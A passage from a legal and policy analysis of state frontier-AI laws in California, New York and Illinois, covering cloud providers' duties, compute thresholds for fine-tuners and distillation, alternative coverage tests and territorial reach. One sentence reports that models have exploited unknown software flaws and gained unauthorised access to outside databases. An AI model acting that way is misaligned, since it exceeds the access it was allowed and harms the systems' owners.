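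Lawyers generally use "in concert" for people who pursue a common plan by agreement, not for people who merely do business with each other. Renting out computing power at the market price shouldn't be enough, even if the cloud company knows what the start-up is training. The argument that they are acting in concert is stronger if their engineers design the model together, and stronger still if both companies will own the weights. Payment in shares or a cut of future sales falls between these cases, because the cloud company then has an interest in the model's success but may still have no say in how the start-up builds it.

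The history of the phrase supports a narrow reading. The California Legislature's text of SB 1047 defined "person" in the same way and gave cluster operators separate, much lighter duties than developers. Those duties would have made little sense if supplying the machines had already made an operator part of the developer. New York and Illinois kept the definition but left out the operators' duties, which is little evidence that they wanted to treat operators as developers.

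### Stakes in laboratories

Cloud companies own large stakes in the laboratories they supply. Whether that makes them affiliates depends on whether one controls the other.

The laws don't define "control", so a court might borrow the usual definition from American securities regulation, which is the power to direct a company's management and policies through votes, by contract or in some other way.

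By that standard, Amazon doesn't control Anthropic. Lichtenberg reported that after Anthropic went public in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. Amazon also holds notes that it can convert into shares while its stake is at or below 12%. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%. Anthropic's seven co-founders control Anthropic through a company they organised, which a preliminary filing projected would have 50.1% of the votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

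Amazon and Google could badly hurt Anthropic as its suppliers, but that power doesn't let them choose its directors or decide which models it trains. Their contracts with Anthropic are still a better argument that they control it than their shares are. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and about $121 billion with Google by July 2033, whether or not it uses the computing. It also warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies may put their own computing needs first and may learn things about its operations that help them compete.

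Microsoft and OpenAI are a closer case. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI at 27% and that of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation at 26%, though later fundraising may have diluted both. Microsoft's stake is slightly larger, but the Foundation appoints the board, so Microsoft probably doesn't have control either. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total.

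A finding that Amazon or Microsoft controls one of these laboratories would make no practical difference. OpenAI and Anthropic each exceed the $500 million revenue threshold many times over without counting an affiliate's revenue. The finding also wouldn't make Amazon or Microsoft a frontier developer, because affiliates don't take on each other's duties.

If a cloud company takes 45% of the votes in the $40 million start-up, appoints half of its board and can veto its budget, a court might well find that the cloud company controls the start-up. The start-up would then need a safety framework, and in Illinois an annual audit, even though its own revenue is less than a tenth of the threshold. A start-up in this position should get advice before signing the investment agreement.

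The disclosure statements need not include all of these stakes. Anthropic went public about six weeks before the New York and Illinois requirements take effect, so it has to list only owners of at least 50% and won't have to name Amazon or Google. OpenAI would have to name Microsoft if it were still private when it filed, because the threshold for private companies is 5%. It is less clear whether Anthropic must name the founders' company, which has a majority of the votes but not of the shares.

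Under SB 1047, courts would also have had to hold affiliated companies jointly liable, despite their formal separation, if the companies had "purposely and unreasonably" structured themselves to limit liability and this would have frustrated recovery of a penalty. The New York and Illinois acts have no such provision. A cloud group that put its training in a subsidiary with few assets would still meet the revenue test, but the state might have to rely on general company law to collect a fine from the parent.

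### SB 1047's rules for computing clusters

SB 1047 would have regulated cloud companies directly, by placing duties on anyone operating a "computing cluster". The bill defined this as a set of machines that could be used to train AI, with a total theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. The machines also had to be "transitively connected" by data-centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second. "Transitively" means that if machines A and C each have a fast link to B, all three belong to the set even if A and C have no direct link.

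The networking condition separates machines that can train a large model together from other collections of computers. Chips that share a training run must exchange their adjustments to the weights at every step. At two bytes per weight, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, which would take 160 seconds to send over a single 100-gigabit link. Large training clusters therefore use many fast links in parallel.

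President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used the same two numbers when it required owners of large clusters to report them to the federal government, but the order covered only machines in a single data centre. SB 1047 dropped that condition, so machines in two neighbouring buildings with a fast enough connection could have counted as one cluster.

The number of chips needed to reach 10^20 operations per second depends on the precision of the arithmetic, which the bill didn't specify. The table below uses the earlier H100 and B200 speeds and assumes that both chips run twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and that the B200's speed doubles again in 4-bit. The last column assumes that the customer trains in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, regardless of the precision used to calculate the cluster's size.

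| Chip and arithmetic used to measure capacity | Chips in the smallest covered cluster | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 101,000 | 29 days |
| H100, 8-bit | 51,000 | 58 days |
| B200, 16-bit | 44,000 | 29 days |
| B200, 8-bit | 22,000 | 58 days |
| B200, 4-bit | 11,000 | 116 days |

Running at full theoretical speed, a cluster of exactly 10^20 operations per second would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days, though no real training run is that efficient. The words "theoretical maximum" support measuring capacity at the chip's fastest precision, which would cover the most clusters.

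Even then, the definition would have missed some clusters that could train the models the bill was about. The bank's 32,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. Their combined peak is about 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 6.3 × 10^19 in 8-bit, both below the threshold, so a cloud company that owned only those chips would have had no duties. Nvidia also advertises double the 8-bit speed for calculations that skip zeros in a fixed pattern. The cluster would be covered if that speed counted as the theoretical maximum, but few developers train large models that way. A threshold of 10^19 would have been a better match for the models in question.

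### What a cluster operator would have had to do

Suppose instead that the cloud company has 110,000 H100s and rents 32,000 of them to the bank. Under the California Legislature's final text, it would have needed written policies and procedures for these steps:

1. **Identify the customer.** The company collects the bank's identity, its business purpose, its means and source of payment, and the email address and telephone details used to verify who it is.
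2. **Assess the customer's plans.** The company assesses whether the bank intends to use the cluster to train a covered model, meaning one above SB 1047's compute and cost thresholds.
3. **Check again for repeat customers.** If the bank repeatedly uses that much computing, the company validates the original information and makes a new assessment before each use.
4. **Log access.** The company keeps the internet addresses from which the bank reaches or administers the machines, with dates and times.
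5. **Keep records.** The company stores records of all this for seven years and gives them to the Attorney General on request.
6. **Be able to shut down.** The company must be able to switch off promptly any resources that the bank is using to train or run models.

These duties would have applied when a customer used enough computing "to train a covered model", whether or not the customer trained anything. A retailer that rented the same chips to run a shopping assistant would have gone through the same checks. The bill also didn't specify a time period. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation could perform 10^26 operations in about eight years, so almost any large, open-ended rental might eventually qualify. It would have been sensible to consider the length and size of each contract.

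The cost condition would have narrowed the checks over time. At the assumed B200 prices, 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic cost $62 million, so a customer would have needed about 1.6 × 10^26 operations to spend $100 million. The bill's lower thresholds for fine-tuning might have widened them, because a cloud company could hardly know which customers were starting from covered weights without asking.

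The bill didn't require a cloud company to turn customers away, inspect their work or report them. If the bank had said it was about to train a covered model, the company could have recorded the answer and continued serving it. The section on clusters also didn't specify when to use the shutdown capability. Developers had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, but the bill didn't explicitly require operators to do the same. That omission could have mattered if the bank's payment systems depended on the model.

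Fines were lower than those for developers, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. The first fine would have been less than 0.04% of the bank's $138 million rental bill. The Attorney General could also have sought an injunction or damages in court.

### Whether customer checks would work

The case for such checks is that cloud companies are few and large, and already hold much of the evidence. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that compute providers could act as intermediaries between regulators and developers by securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and helping to enforce rules. They thought a provider could often tell large-scale training from ordinary use, and estimate the computing involved, using technical information it mostly already has,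 without reading the customer's data.

Billing records alone would clear most customers, and only those above the minimum of about 14 million H100-hours would need a closer look.

The checks would be most useful for models that never leave a company, which are the hardest for states to discover. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked the largest cloud companies for records of which customers had used enough computing power to train a covered model, and what those customers had said they were using it for. But the companies would not have had to send these records automatically, so the attorney general would have had to think to ask.

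Privacy is a reasonable objection to collecting payment details and seven years of access logs, but it is weaker at this scale because a customer that spends $100 million on computing is almost always a company with a negotiated contract. The bill also let cloud companies ask for corporate contact details instead of information about individuals. Confidentiality is a bigger concern. The bank may not want a cloud company that sells its own models to know its plans, and records of who is training what would be valuable to a competitor or a thief.

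The direct cost of checking a few dozen customers would be trivial compared with what those customers pay. Building and testing a reliable shutdown system would cost more, and a mistaken shutdown could cost far more still. But cloud companies already need ways to suspend customers who don't pay or who attack other systems, so they probably have much of the necessary technology already.

The most serious objection is that the bank could split the work. It could perform 5 × 10^25 operations with one cloud company, save the half-trained model and finish with another. Each half would cost about $70 million, so neither company would see enough computing to train a covered model. To resume training, the bank would have to move the weights and some working data, perhaps 14 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. The transfer would take about three hours on a 10-gigabit line. The bank could also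 rent from companies whose clusters fell below 10^20 operations per second. A company with its own machines would face no checks, because it has no customers.

Even after splitting the work, the bank would still have been the developer of a covered model, with all of a developer's duties. But customer checks would have caught companies that were careless or unaware of the law more reliably than those determined to hide. The checks could have worked better if cloud companies had reported large customers to a common register, so that an official could add up each customer's computing use across companies. That would have demanded much more of cloud companies and their customers than anything in SB 1047.

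### The federal proposal and the states since 2024

The federal government was considering customer checks at the same time. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies, and foreign companies reselling their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers. Cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with malicious cyber activity.

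Unlike SB 1047, that proposal would have required identity checks on foreign customers of any size, including someone renting a single machine. But it didn't cover American customers, as SB 1047 did, so the Washington State cloud company wouldn't have had to ask the North Carolina bank anything.

The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump took office in January 2025. His revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks came from an order Trump had signed in January 2021, at the end of his first term. The revocation left that order in place, so the department could have continued with the identity checks alone.

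California, New York and Illinois didn't revive the cluster duties in their frontier laws. The TFAIA did keep one SB 1047 idea about clusters, a public one called CalCompute. According to AGORA's summary, the act sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, which would give researchers and others access to computing. Even under SB 1047, CalCompute might not have had to check its customers, because the operator's duties fell on a "person" and the definition listed only private individuals, businesses and other nongovernmental groups.

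Montana has moved in the opposite direction. Under its Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, government restrictions on the private ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A customer-identification rule might pass that test if it applied only to the very largest users, but the state would have to show why it needed their identities.

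## Whether compute is the right test for downstream firms

Montana's law protects the use of computing power, while California, New York and Illinois treat heavy use of it as a reason to regulate. Regulating heavy use makes sense for a company that trains a model from scratch, because it can hardly get a powerful model any other way. A downstream firm can get one with very little computing power of its own, because another company has already done most of the computation.

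### The case for a compute threshold

Heim and Koessler set out the main argument for compute thresholds in 2024. It has four premises:

1. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model.
2. A more capable model can do more harm.
3. A developer can estimate its compute before training starts.
4. A high threshold affects only a few well-funded developers.

If all four are true, a state can identify the developers worth watching before they have built anything dangerous, and leave everyone else alone.

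The link between compute and capability is based on scaling laws like the *Chinchilla* formula, which relate a model's prediction errors to its training compute. Models with smaller errors usually perform better on useful tasks. Heim and Koessler add that a compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute generally gets a weaker model. But they say this holds "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", and their argument also assumes that the developer trains the model from scratch.

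When a company trains a model from scratch, training compute measures both how capable the model is likely to be and how much the company has spent on it. No single number measures both for a downstream firm. The North Carolina bank's tuned model took 3 × 10^26 operations to produce, of which the bank paid for 5 × 10^22. The total is a fair guide to what the model can do but not to the bank's resources, and the bank's own share is a fair guide only to its effort. Policy arguments alone therefore can't settle whether the original developer's compute should count, because either answer serves only one of the threshold's two purposes.

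### How a small budget can produce a capable model

Fine-tuning is the simplest way to break the link between training compute and capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can match a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^25 operations might therefore perform some tasks as well as an unimproved model trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos examined three other methods.

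Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that **distillation**, in which a student model imitates a larger teacher, can cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by up to about ten times. The evidence for that figure is mixed. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of only 2.5. The MiniMA model used 50 times less compute than its teacher. Other examples compare size instead of compute. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but that doesn't mean it took 7.5 times less compute to train, since compute also depends on the number of training tokens. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of the experiments they drew on were not designed to measure savings in compute.

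DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model provided stronger evidence. DeepSeek fine-tuned several small models on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on a hard school mathematics competition, against 9.3% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. If each sample had 10,000 tokens, training the smallest model on all of them once would take about 7 × 10^19 operations and cost roughly $100 at the H100 prices used earlier. This shows that distillation can transfer a particular skill cheaply. It doesn't show that distillation can reproduce a whole frontier model, because the small model was still far worse than GPT-4o at most other things.

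DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning, using two models with 32 billion parameters each. The one that learned by trial and error scored 47% on the same competition, while the one that learned from R1's outputs scored 72.6%. For a downstream firm with a small model, imitating a stronger one may therefore be cheaper and more effective than doing its own reinforcement learning.

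The bank could do the same by paying a laboratory for a large set of answers from its best model and training a small downloaded model on them. None of the three laws would count the compute used to train the laboratory's model toward the bank's total. It would not count even under the inherited-compute reading, because the laboratory model's weights never become part of the bank's model.

New York's first RAISE Act covered distilled models. The early text from the New York State Senate counted a model as a frontier model if a developer made it by applying "knowledge distillation" to a larger frontier model and the resulting model had "similar or equivalent capabilities". According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the version signed in December 2025 covered distilled models only if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The amended act uses California's definition, which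 has no distillation clause.

For downstream firms, this change matters less than it seems. The first act's duties applied to large developers, meaning those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. If the bank had distilled a laboratory's model for $6 million, it would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. The clause was better suited to a laboratory that trained a huge teacher model and released only the student models distilled from it. If lawmakers had kept the clause when they replaced the spending test with a revenue test, the bank could have fallen into the upper tier.

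**Model expansion** adds new, untrained parameters to a small trained model to make a bigger one. The bigger model learns faster than it would from scratch because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves between 20% and 76% of training compute. The experiments behind that range used models far smaller than frontier ones, and the 76% figure comes from an image-recognition model. One method saved 44.7% on one language model and 22.5% on another.

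California's total includes the compute used to expand a model, since expansion is a "material modification", but not the compute that expansion saves. If the Michigan carmaker would need 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train a model from scratch, a 50% saving would let it build an equally capable model with 6 × 10^25, well below the threshold. This would still cost about $84 million, so expansion is of little use to a company with an ordinary fine-tuning budget.

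**Extra compute at run time** improves a model's answers without changing its weights. A company can have the model write 1,000 answers to a question and keep the best, or let it reason longer before it replies. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of computation per request can make up for about 100 times less training compute. Beyond that, most abilities stop improving, but in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more computation per request can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training. This is probably because software can automatically check a program or a calculation and pick the right answer out of thousands, while no comparable check exists for something like a mortgage letter.

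One proposal is to convert the extra run-time compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. (The proposal's worked example wrongly treats a rise from 10^11 to 10^15 operations as a thousandfold increase, when it is ten-thousandfold.) This conversion would be hard to apply to downstream firms because the company that runs the model decides how much computation to spend on each request and can change that amount at any time, so a bank that had never trained a model could exceed the threshold by requesting more answers from one.

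Cost limits this method. A model trained efficiently with 10^24 operations has about 90 billion parameters, so a 1,000-token answer takes around 1.8 × 10^14 operations and costs about $0.00025 on an H100. A thousand attempts cost 25 cents, which the bank might gladly pay to find a fault in its payment software. Making a thousand attempts at each of ten million customer questions a day would cost $2.5 million a day.

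The table shows what each method might cost a company that wants to match a model trained from scratch with 10^26 operations.

| Method | Estimated saving in training compute | Operations still needed | Cost at $140 million per 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | None | 10^26 | $140 million |
| Model expansion | 20% to 76% | 2.4 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 | $34 million to $112 million |
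| Distillation | 60% to 90% | 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 | $14 million to $56 million |
| Extra run-time compute | About 99% | 10^24 | $1.4 million, plus far more for each answer |

These figures exclude the training of the teacher or starting model. They also apply to frontier models only if savings measured on small models carry over, which nobody has shown publicly. But even if the true savings are half as large, compute is a much weaker guide to capability for a company that builds on other models than for one that starts from scratch.

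Reinforcement learning weakens the case for a compute test even for laboratories. Heim and Koessler pointed out that scaling laws describe pre-training compute, and that no comparable evidence supported a threshold based on total training compute. California's act counts an operation used for reinforcement learning the same as one used for pre-training, although it may do much more for a model's reasoning. This matters more as later training stages grow, as they did with DeepSeek's R1.

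AI capabilities have also advanced without a known increase in the size of the largest training runs. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the TFAIA, describes striking advances in mathematics and coding in the year after the act passed. Yet the largest known run was still Grok 4's, from 2025. Larger runs may be secret, so this is only weak evidence that capability no longer tracks training compute.

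### Harm, foresight and the number of firms

The evidence that capable models can do harm is stronger than it was in 2024. Singer and colleagues note that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. That evidence does not establish how much danger a downstream firm adds. If the bank tunes weights that anyone can download, a criminal does not need the bank's version. The danger grows if the bank connects the model to its payment systems and lets it act without approval, but neither step requires training.

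The premise that developers can estimate compute in advance is true for the bank's own training. It fails if the bank must also know how much compute was used to train a base model or teacher model, because developers usually keep that figure secret.

How many firms the threshold affects depends on whose compute counts and where the line is. If only a company's own compute counts, no firm outside the technology industry is known to have reached 10^26 operations. Such firms could be covered if California lowers the threshold. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the bill would extend the state's rules to more companies, and *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of the bill's text, says it would lower the threshold to 10^25 operations.

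Mowshowitz expects its meaningful restrictions to fall only on frontier laboratories. Other companies should probably pay attention too, because at the H100 prices, 10^25 operations cost $14 million, or 0.07% of the bank's annual revenue. Saudi Aramco's Metabrain may already be above the proposed line.

A lower threshold would also affect heavy fine-tuning. If AB 1 still counts computing power "the person has used", the $56 million and $28 million tuning jobs described earlier, at 4 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 operations, would each make the tuner a frontier developer. The $70,000 job would still fall below the threshold by a factor of 200.

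### Compute as a first filter

These objections predate all three laws. In July 2024, the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that training compute was a poor proxy for risk and that fixed thresholds could soon become obsolete. Hooker wrote that thresholds don't account for many techniques that greatly improve a model without adding to its training compute. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter argued the same year that developers have a reason to keep a model below the threshold, and that doing so doesn't necessarily make the model less dangerous.

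Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misunderstood what thresholds were for. They agreed that compute was a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They thought regulators should use it only to identify models that deserve a closer look, and then use better evidence to decide what the developer must do. They also expected efficiency gains to make compute a worse proxy gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

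That is a good defence of a filter that leads to a second stage. The state laws partly fit that description, since they mostly require disclosure and leave safety measures to the developer. But they have no second stage for deciding who is covered. A bank that trains a harmless but very large general model can't apply for an exemption, and an official can't extend the law to a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. European law lets a provider above the European threshold argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and it lets the European Commission designate a model below that threshold.

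For downstream firms, the bigger weakness of a compute filter is the models it misses. If the filter wrongly includes the bank, the bank faces some paperwork and, in Illinois, an audit. But a filter based on the bank's own compute will almost never include a tuned or distilled model, however capable, so no one takes the closer look that Heim and Koessler had in mind.

### Tests based on the firm

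One alternative is a test based on the kind of company instead of how it trained a particular model. In 2025, the policy writers Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed using a company's spending on AI research and development. The main advantage is that a company can't avoid coverage by distilling or expanding a model, or by shifting computation to run time, because its research budget covers all of these.

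Lawmakers and campaigners have drafted several tests that include spending. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover a company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, includes among its tests more than $500 million a year in AI research spending and more than 500 AI employees, along with a separate requirement about the capability of the company's systems.

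A bank that only fine-tunes a model would fall below all of the spending thresholds. If it spent $168 million training a model from scratch with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, Michigan's bill would cover it, but a test requiring $500 million in research spending would not. Neither would cover a company that only hosts other firms' models. But the giant cloud companies also do a great deal of AI research, so a research spending test would cover them as firms. Legislators would have to specify whether the companies' duties extended to models they only host.

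It is hard to decide which spending and which companies should count. A carmaker that spends $600 million a year on driverless cars does a lot of AI research, but its driving model is probably not a foundation model. The ballot measure also lists more than $500 million in revenue from "AI-enabled products or services". A bank that uses AI to approve loans might exceed that without training any models, so excluding it would depend mostly on the capability requirement. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) uses a similarly loose term when it recommends baseline standards that "all AI companies" must follow, which leaves open whether a bank with its own model is an AI company.

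Curl's proposal to cover only companies with a substantial AI business has the same weakness. Research spending is a better measure because it is at least a number, but companies don't usually report in their accounts how much of it goes to AI.

### Tests based on capability

Measuring what a model can do would be more direct. Heim and Koessler accept that capability is a better guide to risk than compute, but they reject it as a first filter because nobody can test a model before it exists. Testing also costs more than counting operations, and a company that faces new duties if its model scores well has little reason to help it score well.

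California came close to adopting a test based on performance. Pistillo and Villalobos quote a May 2024 draft of SB 1047 that also applied to models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. No known model had passed 10^26 operations by the end of that year, so companies would have had to compare their models with one that might not exist. As methods improved, models trained with less and less compute would have met that fixed standard.

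A capability test could measure either the finished model or what tuning added to it. The bank's $70,000 version would meet the first kind of test, because it can do nearly everything that the laboratory's original can. The second kind fits downstream firms much better. It would exclude the bank, which tuned its model to write mortgage letters, but include a drug company that used the same budget to teach a model about dangerous pathogens. It resembles Europe's test of whether a modification significantly changes a model, without the one-third rule of thumb. But someone would have to test the model before and after tuning, and repeat the work for each new version.

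Under either approach, a host would not become a developer by running another company's model, unless the law also covered operators. Hosts could still help by giving evaluators access to the models they host.

Another option is to count "effective" or adjusted compute, which is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance from scratch. A distilled model that took 10^25 operations but performed like a 10^26 model would count as 10^26. In practice, this is a capability test expressed in units of compute, and it is harder to apply than it seems because nobody can work out the adjusted figure without first measuring performance.

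California is building some of what a capability test would need. The Governor says that two recently signed bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up both a framework for independent organisations that assess models for safety and a state registry of AI auditors. These could make testing more consistent, but a bank would still not know, before it starts training, whether the law will cover it.

### Tests based on users and effects

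A state could also look at how many people use a model or, as Newsom suggested in his veto message, whether it operates in a high-risk setting. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models, although a developer can't know that number before release.

This kind of test would distinguish between uses that the current laws treat alike. A tuned model that drafts letters for 300 employees would fall outside it, but the same model would be covered if it answered questions from ten million customers or moved money between accounts. The test would also put more responsibility on cloud companies, which know how many customers use each model they host and can stop serving it. Its weakness is that a model with very few users can still help one of them build a weapon, the sort of catastrophe the three laws are mainly about.

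The table compares the tests, assuming that the bank does no other AI research and that the hosting company trains no models.

| Test | Bank tuning for $70,000 | Bank training from scratch for $168 million | Company that only hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own compute above 10^26 | No | Yes | No |
| Compute including the original developer's | Yes | Yes | No |
| More than $500 million a year in AI research | No | No | No |
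| Michigan's spending test | No | Yes | No |
| Capability of the finished model | Probably | Depends on test results | No, unless operators count |
| Capability added by the firm | Probably not | Depends on test results | No |
| Number of users | Only if widely used | Only if widely used | Yes, if its models are popular |

No single test gives a sensible answer in every column, but a legislature could use different tests for different duties. It could reasonably require a safety framework only from companies that do a lot of training, because writing one takes expertise and money. Incident reporting costs almost nothing until something goes wrong, so a state could require it from anyone who operates or modifies a frontier model. That would close the gap in which nobody has to tell the state if the bank's tuned model causes a catastrophe, without making the bank write a framework for a model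 it barely changed.

### California's review of the definitions

California's Department of Technology does not appear to have published a draft of its first recommendations, which are due by 1 January 2027. Singer and colleagues write that which companies the act should cover is one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

Three of the criteria listed by the California Department of Technology matter most to downstream firms: early determination, simplicity and outside verification.

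A company's own compute does well on all three. The bank can budget for it in advance, the arithmetic is manageable, and a cloud company can check the total without seeing the bank's data. Adding the original developer's compute makes the total much harder to determine early and to verify. Adding a teacher model's compute makes it harder still, since an outsider would have to establish where the training text came from. Research spending can be determined early if the law uses last year's accounts, but outsiders can't easily verify how much of the budget went to AI. Capability and user numbers usually become clear too late.

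The criteria therefore favour keeping a compute test and stating that only the company's own compute counts. The department could recommend this clarification in one sentence, and it would settle a legal question that the current wording leaves open for thousands of fine-tuners.

The act also requires the department to consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. If a federal law or regulation defines these terms, the department must align its own definitions with the federal ones as far as the act's purposes allow. Europe's threshold of 10^25 is an obvious comparison, and AB 1 would use the same number.

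But the review's stated aim of keeping the definition at the frontier favors raising the threshold. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a threshold of 10^26 in early 2025 would need to reach 2.5 × 10^27 by early 2027 to keep pace. Heim and Koessler saw reasons to lower a threshold, because better methods produce more capability from the same compute, and to raise it, because cheaper computing brings in companies with fewer resources. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), its comments on the report behind the TFAIA, the nonprofit LawAI agreed that numerical thresholds would need updating and defended them as a way to keep regulation narrow.

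Raising the threshold to 2.5 × 10^27 operations would exempt the bank that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26, while lowering it to AB 1's 10^25 would cover the bank even if it used only a tenth of that compute. The fine-tuning bank would be exempt at either threshold as long as only its own compute counted.

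## What connects a model to a state

A company that crosses a state's threshold, wherever it is set, must comply only if the act covers what the company did, the state's courts have power over the company, and the Constitution allows the rule. The constitutional question depends mainly on the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits state laws that burden trade between states. It matters only if the first two conditions are met.

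An act's coverage doesn't always match the power of the state's courts. Illinois courts can hear any claim against a retailer with its head office in Chicago, but if the retailer trains a frontier model in Iowa for its staff there, the Illinois Act may not apply. The reverse can happen with a foreign laboratory, where the act covers the model but the state's courts have no power over the company that made it.

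### The words of the acts

Only New York has a general rule for what connects a model to the state. Under section 1425 of the New York State Senate's text, the act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. The words "in part" make this test easy to meet. If a Texas company has ten engineers in Brooklyn writing the software that trains its model, it has developed the model partly in New York.

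The clause limits which models the act covers, not which companies. If the North Carolina bank has one frontier model that stays entirely in Charlotte and another that runs in Manhattan, it has duties in New York only for the second. If the second model causes a critical safety incident in Ohio, the bank must still report it to New York, because a developer must report any such incident involving a model the act covers, wherever it happens.

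Section 1425 also doesn't specify whose deployment or operation of a model counts. Suppose a hospital in Buffalo obtains a Texas laboratory's open weights and runs them on its own machines. The model is now operating in New York, so on a literal reading the laboratory needs a safety framework there even if it has never dealt with anyone in the state. Under the narrower rule on disclosure statements, "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing, so the hospital's activity alone wouldn't oblige the laboratory to file.

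Illinois copied the disclosure rule but not section 1425. In the Illinois General Assembly's enrolled text, the only territorial limit on coverage is in Section 18, which requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement if it builds, deploys or runs a frontier model "in whole or in part" in Illinois. There is no such limit in the sections on frameworks, audits and incident reports. Latham & Watkins nevertheless treats activity in Illinois as a condition of the whole act. That is a sensible result, and Section 18 gives it some support. The companies that file must pay the full cost of administering the act, which suggests that lawmakers thought of them as the companies they were regulating. The attorney general could answer that lawmakers knew how to write a territorial limit and chose to include it only in Section 18.

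California's act sets no territorial limit in its definitions, duties or penalties (*California SB 53*, 2025, AGORA copy). DLA Piper (2025) also notes this, but other lawyers disagree about what it means. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* warns that California's act may apply outside the state, while an article on JD Supra says that training a frontier model in California triggers it. The text doesn't support the JD Supra reading, which would exempt a Texas laboratory with ten million Californian customers. But courts don't usually interpret a statute's silence as unlimited reach, which would extend the act to a Paris laboratory whose model no Californian had ever used.

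### How courts fill the gaps

Courts in all three states presume that legislators didn't mean to regulate events outside their state. The presumption is a rule of interpretation, so a statute can override it with clear wording.

In California's leading case, *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp* (2011), three instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona claimed unpaid overtime for training customers of Oracle, a software company then based in California. Each had worked between 20 and 110 days in California over about three years. The state's supreme court held that California's overtime law covered these nonresidents for full days and weeks they worked in the state. It rejected a claim under California's unfair competition law for overtime worked in other states. Oracle had made the decision not to pay mainly at its California headquarters, but only the failure to pay was unlawful, and the agreed facts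 didn't show that this happened in California.

Analysis under the TFAIA starts with where the unlawful act happens, which is hard to determine because most violations are failures to act. The attorney general could argue that a company that doesn't send a required summary to a California agency has failed to act in California, but that would be true of every developer in the world. It makes more sense to ask where the company took the action that created the duty. A transparency report is due when a company deploys a model, so a customer in California should be enough. The framework and the summaries of internal risk don't depend on deployment, and for a model with no outside users, the only possible links to the state are training and internal use.

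The attorney general has a better argument from the act's purpose. A model in Texas could help someone attack Los Angeles, and California's presumption against applying its laws outside the state does not hold if a court can reasonably infer a wider intention from a law's purpose or history. The instruction to construe the act liberally also supports this argument. But the court in *Sullivan* also said it would avoid a reading that raised serious constitutional doubts if the words allowed another. A California court would most likely require some training, deployment or use in the state, which is close to the requirement in New York's law.

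*Sullivan* bears more directly on whistleblowers, because California put their protections in its Labor Code. A safety researcher from Texas who spends whole weeks at a laboratory in San Francisco has a good claim to those protections. A colleague who does the same job from Austin probably doesn't, even if managers in San Francisco decided to retaliate.

In *Global Reins. Corp.-U.S. Branch v Equitas Ltd* (2012), Chief Judge Lippman dismissed a claim brought under New York's antitrust statute. The New York branch of a German reinsurer had bought cover at Lloyd's of London, where the underwriters later handed their old claims to a single company, Equitas. The reinsurer complained that this ended competition over how fairly claims were paid. Lippman found that the arrangement had no particular connection with New York and that the loss fell there only because the branch was there. For the statute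 to reach a purely foreign conspiracy, the conspiracy would have needed "a very close nexus" with harm to competition in the state.

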